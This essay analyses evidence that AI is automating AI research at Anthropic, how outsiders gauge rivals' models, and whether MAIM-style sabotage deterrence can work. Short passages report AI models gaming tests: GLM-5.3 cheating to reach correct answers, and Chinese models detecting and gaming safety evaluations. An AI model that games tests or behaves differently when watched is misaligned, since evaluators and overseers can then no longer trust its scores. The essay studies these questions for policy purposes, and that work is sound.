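*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the keenest users determine how soon AI matters, and that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The group expects very rapid progress, with recursive self-improvement beginning within two to ten years.

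The reply also defends the idea of superintelligence against the charge of vagueness. "Size" can mean height, weight or volume, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, people may disagree about whether one AI system is smarter than another, but a large enough difference would make the disagreement unimportant. This is a fair answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't establish when a system would cross the threshold, and a rival would have to act while the difference was still small enough to dispute.

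The two sides disagree less about recursive improvement than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as limited computing power, the need for real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong and that recursive improvement might cause some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They say definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, because AGI could arrive long before or long after recursive improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no discontinuity, but compares progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

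Recursion could still have a real threshold, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one improvement in AI takes 12 months, and each improved system helps researchers make the next improvement of equal size in 20 percent less time. The tenth improvement then takes about seven weeks. But easy ideas run out, and if each improvement instead takes 20 percent longer than the last, the tenth takes more than five years. The threshold is the point where each improvement takes exactly as long as the one before. Progress slows if each takes longer than the last and keeps accelerating if each takes less time, without any sudden jump.

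A nuclear reactor has a similar dividing line, called criticality, at which each splitting atom causes on average one more to split. Operators can find this point by counting neutrons. An AI developer would have to compare the timing of improvements that come months apart, while also adding chips and hiring staff. If the second improvement came sooner than the first, the cause might be the AI or the extra chips and staff. The developer might need to see several more improvements before it could be confident that the process was sustaining itself. Some strategists nevertheless propose recursion as a red line, because they fear waiting for certainty would leave no time to respond.

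### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic has tried several ways of measuring how far AI has taken over its research. Tests of individual tasks became less useful because the models were reaching the highest possible scores. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions. METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without automating all of it.

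Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in them.

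The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. At "Leading", the level just below complete autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. By August, more than 90 percent of the work had reached at least the "collaborates" level. Claude did none of the measured work with complete autonomy.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, with no single moment of recursion. The figures fit the second part of that prediction, since no particular day between February and August stands out. But a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is hardly gradual, and it fits the steep increase that the AI Futures Project expected.

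Even so, the rise in the share may exaggerate the rise in capability. If Claude was already doing large parts of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The tasks rated may also underrepresent decisions about which research to pursue, which may leave fewer written records than programming does, and people may still make most of those decisions. An AI system rating its own maker's use of AI might also be biased, though comparing the February and August ratings would cancel some of that bias if it stayed the same.

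Extending the trend is also risky, because the date depends on the curve chosen. A straight line from 1 percent in February through 26 percent in August would have Claude leading half of the work in about February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, would reach half in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

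### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's policy defines its threshold for research by AI in terms of speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The threshold requires that the company observe or expect overall capability to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be automation by AI, not growth in compute or other resources.

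In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By then Anthropic had said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it.

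METR based its wider estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

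How much of the acceleration is due to AI is equally uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 in total, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.7. Anthropic would then be close to the threshold if all causes count, but clearly short of it if only AI counts. Cotra's reading is more generous because she treats the second condition as met when AI is plausibly the main cause.

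The choice of baseline matters too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. It linked the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This speedup came long before Claude led much research. METR's baseline begins just before the change, so most of it falls in the faster period.

Anthropic and its critics have also disagreed about how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Capability depends on both compute and methods. If the two contributed equally and only methods improved faster, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding new methods takes both researchers' time and experiments on chips. Under a simple economic formula that gives these equal importance, researchers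 must work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in methods. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas have already been found.

Anthropic had earlier claimed that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold increase in staff productivity, ten times the fourfold increase its staff had reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Anthropic staff now informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. That is enough to double progress by Redwood's or Cotra's estimate, but far too little by Anthropic's earlier one. The staff reports may also be inflated, for the same reasons that METR distrusted the February survey.

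Using the same company's figures, the date of "crossing" changes with the definition:

| Possible threshold | Evidence | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adopts | Low single digits before February 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 | Between those dates |
| Claude leads a quarter of AI research work | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | About August 2026 |
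| Progress doubles, whatever the cause | METR's central estimate is 1.9 | Between July 2026 and some time after October |
| AI alone doubles progress | About 1.7 on METR's central figures | Not by October 2026 |
| Claude leads half of AI research work | Extrapolation from February and August | Between October 2026 and mid-2027 |
| Claude does some research work with complete autonomy | None of the measured work in August 2026 | Not by August 2026 |

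The code figures in the first row come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Better access to the company would make some of these dates more precise, but it would not settle which threshold matters. Access did not settle the measurements either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explained that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain about how to combine it.

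A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. Discussing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would revise the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. He also expected a company to take precautions with an obviously risky model that had not technically crossed its threshold. If he is right, the official date of a crossing will depend partly on how dangerous the company already believes its model is.

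## What can outsiders learn about a rival's AI capability?

METR had access to some of Anthropic's confidential evidence but could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A foreign government usually has access to much less. It can test the models a company releases, read its papers, follow its spending, recruit its staff, and study incidents in which someone used its models. Released models provide the strongest evidence, and the US government has been testing Chinese ones since 2025.

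### Government tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Anyone with enough chips can run these models privately, so the developer cannot see the questions or substitute another model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models this way. In May 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

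CAISI combines many tests into one score with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates all the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI measures the lag as the time since an American model first performed at V4 Pro's level. It matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

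By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as some of CAISI's results show:

| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
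| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

A developer can choose which results to report, and a model's training data may have included public test questions. But V4 Pro also did badly on hacking challenges from a public platform, scoring 32 percent compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5, so familiarity with the questions is probably not the whole explanation. The mathematics contest is also too easy to distinguish between the best models.

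Estimates for later models vary with the skill tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in June. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the same model's hacking ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry measured the hacking ability of its successor, GLM-5.3.

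| Source | Model and skill | Time behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | V4 Pro, overall | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI gives a range for the gap because GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026 on short tasks but only one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Some published figures measure the gap in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, which nobody can convert into months without knowing how quickly scores on that measure rise.

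These tests come well after the advance. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about five weeks after the announcement, and Z.ai must have had the model for some time before announcing it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that the company attributed all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to further post-training on the same base model. If so, there was no new pre-training run for a foreign agency to notice.

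Testers may also disagree about a model they can all download. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model yet at hacking. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likened it to the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build a complete software attack by itself. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading models. Irregular also found that the model cheated to reach some correct answers (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026), so a raw score could overstate its skill.

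A score may also be too low if the model recognises the test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. Chinese models had almost none of this ability only a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

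Some testers have a stake in the result. Anthropic, for example, competes with Z.ai. When NIST released its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it fixed its set of tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, which leaves less room for bias. Other researchers can also run the published weights themselves, but developers seldom give them much help. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a survey of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies. Only nine of those releases had a published safety result by the day of launch.

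### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers would need as many chips as expected. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a report in the national security publication The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Many leading American developers said the same. The Cipher Brief inferred that US intelligence agencies had not warned of what DeepSeek had achieved.

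DeepSeek had revealed a lot about R1 before releasing it, though. In November 2024 it put a public preview of the model on its website. In late December it published the weights of V3 and a technical report that mentioned using R1 outputs. A careful reader could have learned a month before the release that DeepSeek had a strong base model and was training it to reason. American officials may have overlooked this because they expected export controls on chips to keep Chinese companies further behind, much as American analysts in 1947 had trusted their figures for Soviet uranium.

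Nvidia's shares also fell without any new technical disclosure, just after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart and while many people were hearing of the company for the first time. One could reasonably date outsiders' knowledge of the advance to the preview, the V3 report, the release of R1 or the day the market fell.

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, caused a similar surprise with Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by 6 to 12 months. K3 beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile", and DW put it at a few months.

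One week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had trouble hosting the model and ran only a few tests. Even so, their results suggest that K3 had caught up in some kinds of work and was well behind in others, which a headline about the American lead could not convey.

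An agency that followed only DeepSeek after January 2025 would also have missed much of this progress. In November 2025, CAISI named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model. By April 2026 DeepSeek had the most capable Chinese model, and in June Z.ai probably had the best open model from any country.

Views differed just as much at the end of the year. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting with the House's select committee on China, wrote that a safe six-month lead could no longer be assumed in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. A week later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

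### Stronger models that developers keep back

A released model shows that its developer could build something at least that good by the release date, but the developer may have something better. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. CAISI tested it and included the results in its assessment of GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, while Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship public model until June, scored 38. On PortBench the scores were 80 and 61.

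A foreign tester who judged Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would therefore have underestimated the company considerably. The error would have been smaller for American AI as a whole, because OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on PortBench and beat Mythos Preview on one of the two hacking tests. CAISI ran all three models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer might not have seen the full abilities of even the public models.

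Unreleased models also affect the estimates of China's lag. CAISI's figure of eight months compared publicly released models. If G is that public lag, a is how far the best unreleased American model is ahead of the best public one, and c is the same for China, all in months, then

true lag = G + a − c

As an invented example, if a were 4 and c were 1, the true lag would be 11 months. If a were 1 and c were 4, it would be 5 months. American officials may know something about a, and Chinese officials something about c, but neither side can readily observe both.

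Chinese companies have had good reason to keep c small, because publishing strong models wins them users abroad. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American testers would lose their best evidence, and the public lag would grow even if Chinese developers kept progressing at the same rate.

A model's quality may also be a poor guide to how fast its developer could advance alone. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. Axios reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of training on millions of exchanges with American systems. If the accusation is true, the companies' models are no less useful to the people who run them, but the companies might progress more slowly without access to American models'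 outputs.

### Papers, purchases, people and incidents

Published research can explain how a developer achieved a result, which outsiders can rarely learn from testing the model. DeepSeek described R1's training in enough detail for others to copy the method. But papers usually appear with the model or after it, and companies leave out whatever they want to keep from competitors. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, the hardware and the training method.

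When a rival's scientists stop publishing, their silence can be a clue that they are working in secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission and noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb, and he was right. The same inference is weaker for AI, because companies have commercial reasons for secrecy and many stopped describing their methods years ago.

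Spending and chip purchases show how much a developer could attempt. Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so it now has to publish accounts, but investors see them only months after the money is spent. Data on chip purchases can lead outsiders to overestimate or underestimate a rival. In a hypothetical example from AI Frontiers, American officials notice a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips and mistake it for a push towards superintelligence, when the government is preparing a national cloud computing service. Smuggled chips do not appear in trade statistics, and Axios describes extensive networks that supply them to Chinese companies.

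A well-placed employee could reveal much more, including the scores of unreleased models and the company's plans. AI Frontiers expects China to find such sources more easily than the United States, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. But stolen secrets do not always show how capable a rival's AI is. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files were mainly about the chips and software in Google's data centres, so they would help someone build a similar system but would not show how good Google's next model was.

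The best evidence a spy could obtain would be the model's weights, since the spy's government could then run any test it liked. But it would also have the model, whereas a photograph of a bomb does not give anyone a bomb. A company that discovers such a theft cannot tell whether the thief wanted to measure its progress or use its work, and has little reason to believe the thief only wanted to measure it.

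Attacks and accidents sometimes reveal what models can do outside a laboratory. The House committees cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is evidence that such tools can help against real defences, which simulated networks often lack. It does not show how much of the work the attacker did. It also does not show that DeepSeek was involved, because anyone can download the model.

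An attacker may also use another country's model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, two months before the public learned of it. The incident was evidence of what an American model could do, though the hackers were probably Chinese.

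### Mathematical proofs as demonstrations

In all these cases, outsiders collect evidence that a developer has made available for other reasons or has tried to hide. A developer can also deliberately demonstrate its capabilities. The closest thing to a public test so far came in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics and computer science, including the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859.

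On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof used a completely new construction. On 5 October Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), which overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

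OpenAI supplied a version of its proof for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Lean can quickly check the proof, which mathematicians had failed to find for decades. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the whole argument. Any government can do both without trusting OpenAI.

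Like a first nuclear test, such a proof has a public date, every country learns of it at once, and nobody can fake a valid one. A company could pass off human work as a machine's only if mathematicians had solved the problem and were willing to give up the credit, which is hard to believe after several such results in a few weeks.

A proof found by an AI system does not show which model was used, how much computing power the search took, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders depend on the company for that information. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, and The Quantum Insider reported that the start-up's system found the proof on the third day of a run. The system used a non-public Anthropic model, so an observer who knew only the start-up's name would have wrongly credited it with much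 of the capability. The amount of human help also varies. Radar Digital reported in December that Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning and needs no laboratory work. A model that proves a famous conjecture is clearly capable of long and original reasoning. It may still be poor at managing a project for months, and the proof gives little indication of whether the model could help a beginner grow a virus.

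The date of publication is only the latest possible date for the advance. To show that it had the result earlier, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the proof, a short code that it could not practically produce from any other text, and release the proof itself later. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram that he solved for readers two years later. Outsiders can learn the earlier date this way only if the developer wants them to.

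### Revealing, hiding and bluffing

Brendan Green and Austin Long studied the choice between concealing and revealing military capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020). A state that reveals a hidden capability may deter or impress its rival, but the rival can then start work on a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that a state loses less by revealing a capability if it has other ways to do the same job or if its rival can do little in response, and that it should conceal a capability that is both unique and easy to counter.

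Hacking is an example of the trade-off. If an agency shows that it can enter a rival's network through a particular software flaw, the rival will probably repair that flaw. The general ability to find flaws lasts longer. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Each confirmed flaw was evidence of the model's skill, and repairing one did not stop the model from finding others.

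A developer loses little by revealing that its model has proved a theorem, because rivals cannot develop a countermeasure to a theorem. Giving the public access to the model is riskier, since competitors can train on its answers. OpenAI avoided this risk after the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad by announcing its result while withholding the model. Companies also have other reasons to publicise their achievements, such as attracting customers, investors and staff. A secret government project would have none of these reasons, so the relative openness of AI development so far may not last if states take over the most advanced work.

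An announcement without a demonstration may be a bluff. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, when it had only a handful that could reach the United States. American satellite photographs exposed the exaggeration within a few years, but photographs could not expose a false claim about an unreleased AI model. Rivals can ask for a demonstration, but the developer can refuse for security reasons whether or not it is bluffing. Milder exaggeration is common, and DeepSeek's favourable choice of tests for V4 Pro may be an example.

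A company's warning about its own model is hard to interpret when it first appears. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was too good at hacking to release immediately, which could have been responsible caution, advertising, or both. Outsiders could check the claim once Z.ai released the weights, and they found the model unusually capable for an open one.

It is easier to pretend to be weaker than stronger. AI Frontiers suggests that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower, so that a rival does not sabotage the work. A developer can create much the same impression by releasing an older model or saying nothing. It can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it cannot prove that it has nothing better, just as Iraq could not prove in 2002 that it had no hidden weapons. A state therefore has more reason to believe a rival's verifiable success than its apparent weakness.

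### How much should each kind of evidence change an estimate?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. An analyst starts with the odds that a rival has some capability and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the rival has the capability / chance of the evidence if it does not)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the analyst starts at a probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. A signal like a nuclear test appears in 95 percent of true cases and 0.01 percent of false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 9,500. Seeing it raises the odds to 500 to 1, or a probability of about 99.8 percent.

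Suppose the analyst has only three weak indicators, such as a large chip purchase, a hiring drive and a sudden halt in publication, with likelihood ratios of 2, 2 and 1.5. If they are independent, they multiply the odds by 6, giving odds of 6 to 19, or a probability of 24 percent. It would take 14 independent indicators, each with a ratio of 2, to match the single strong signal.

To interpret the absence of a signal, the analyst needs to know how often that signal appears in true and false cases. In this example, the three weak indicators appear in 60, 40 and 30 percent of true cases and in 30, 20 and 20 percent of false ones, which gives the ratios above. If all three are absent, the odds are multiplied by (0.4/0.7) × (0.6/0.8) × (0.7/0.8), or 0.375. The table adds a voluntary demonstration, such as a mathematical proof, that appears in only 20 percent of true cases and 0.01 percent of false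 ones. It also includes results for a second analyst, who starts at 50 percent.

| Invented evidence | Starting at 5% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Test-like signal appears | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| No test-like signal | 0.26% | 4.8% |
| Voluntary demonstration appears | 99.1% | 99.95% |
| No voluntary demonstration | 4.0% | 44% |
| All three weak indicators appear | 24% | 86% |
| None of the weak indicators appears | 1.9% | 27% |

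A voluntary demonstration is almost as convincing as the test-like signal, because false ones are just as rare. The analysts learn very little from the absence of a demonstration, because most developers with the capability would not have given one. The two analysts nearly agree after seeing the strong signal, but the weak indicators leave them at 24 and 86 percent. Two officials could therefore read the same intelligence reports on a rival's AI program and reasonably reach opposite conclusions.

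These results depend on the assumed probabilities and on treating the weak indicators as independent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without a test explosion, so a 95 percent chance of seeing the signal may be too high for a state that wants to hide its arsenal. If the chance were 60 percent, seeing the signal would still raise the first analyst's estimate to 99.7 percent, but not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 2.1 percent. The weak indicators may also share a cause. If a company buys chips, hires engineers and stops publishing because it is preparing an ordinary commercial product, the analyst should not count these as three separate pieces of evidence. Counting only one, with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the estimate from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent.

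## What does the missing event do to deterrence?

In the invented example above, three weak indicators led an analyst to put the chance of a rival's breakthrough at 24 percent. A government with that estimate might wish it had threatened the rival earlier to stop it from trying. But a threat restrains a rival only if the rival expects to be attacked if it crosses the line and left alone if it doesn't. A government that can't tell whether a rival has crossed the line may attack one that held back and overlook one that didn't.

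### The threat in MAIM

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rests on a prediction by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that no major power will wait for a rival to turn a superintelligence against it, and that each will sabotage any project it thinks is close to that point. A project that escaped its developers' control would endanger other states too, so they would have a reason to intervene whether or not they expected the rival to succeed. The main parties are the United States and China, and each threatens the other with sabotage.

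The possible attacks escalate from spies or hackers secretly sabotaging a training run to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To keep states from escalating by mistake, the three authors also recommend talks about what would bring a response, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

The threat applies to "destabilizing AI projects", which the paper does not define precisely. Hendrycks later gave an example of a red line, an action that a state says or implies will bring a response. His example was thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expected this intelligence recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

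To carry out the threat, a government has to know whether people still direct the rival's research and whether the project could produce a decisive lead. It also has to tell that project apart from a company's ordinary work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap between the two countries is what counts. A government therefore has to account for unreleased models on both sides.

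MAIM resembles Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, mainly in name. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM works by pre-emption, and they compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They object to critics who judge MAIM by MAD's assumptions. But pre-emption demands more of intelligence agencies than retaliation does, because the government has to act on a judgement about work inside a foreign laboratory.

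### Arnold's four obstacles and two errors

Jason Ross Arnold, whose essay in AI Frontiers supplied the example of the misread chip stockpile, sees four obstacles to this kind of observation:

- **Poor proxies.** Counts of chips and data centres can miss progress that comes from better algorithms, model designs or use of data.
- **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and put it to use before its rivals have a clear picture. In the fastest scenario Arnold considers, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the final rise to superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days.
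- **Dispersed work.** At least a dozen American laboratories were developing leading models when Arnold wrote, some of them at several sites. The AI tools that might help inspectors to follow them all did not yet exist.
- **Espionage.** A rival may treat spying on its progress as an attempt to win the race.

These obstacles can produce two errors. In a false alarm, a government mistakes harmless activity for a bid for dominance and sabotages it, and the victim may retaliate. In the opposite error, it misses a real bid and does nothing. Arnold worries that fear of missing a real bid will push states to attack early. He also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The reasoning behind that spiral is weaker for AI than for nuclear missiles, because bombing a rival's data centres does not remove its ability to bomb one's own, and may provoke it to do so.

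Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but attribute these dangers to the race itself. They are right that a government that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that adopts MAIM prepares its attacks in advance, which makes them quicker and easier to launch. It also warns its rivals to expect attacks, which gives them a reason to hide their work. Inspections could more than offset these added risks if the rivals allowed them.

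### A red line that outsiders cannot monitor

MIRI tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn largely from Michael Mazarr's work on the subject at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation:

| Condition | MIRI's difficulty with MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | A model trained for ordinary programming may also become better at AI research |
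| The threatening state can monitor the red line | Outsiders cannot follow the relevant advances reliably |
| It can communicate the red line clearly | The paper does not define the line precisely |
| It has a credible ability to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| It has a credible will to do so | Open attacks carry high diplomatic and military risks |
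| The threatened cost exceeds what the rival could gain | A delay is a small cost beside the prospect of world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could lead its leaders to gamble |

The monitoring condition causes the most trouble. If the red line is fully automated research, a rival can use AI for more and more of its work and stop just short of it. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state takes a series of steps that are each too small to justify a response. The remaining step could also take very little time, because the same systems might write commercial software one week and design a weapon against a nuclear arsenal soon afterwards. The other side would have to detect the change and respond almost at once.

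Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to interfere. They do not count research in which AI only assists as recursion, so Anthropic had not reached that point in August 2026. But outsiders know this because Anthropic published its figures, and a rival can use the months to interfere only after it notices that recursion has started. If METR could not be sure about Anthropic's progress even with confidential evidence, a foreign agency could spend most of the available time deciding whether recursion had begun.

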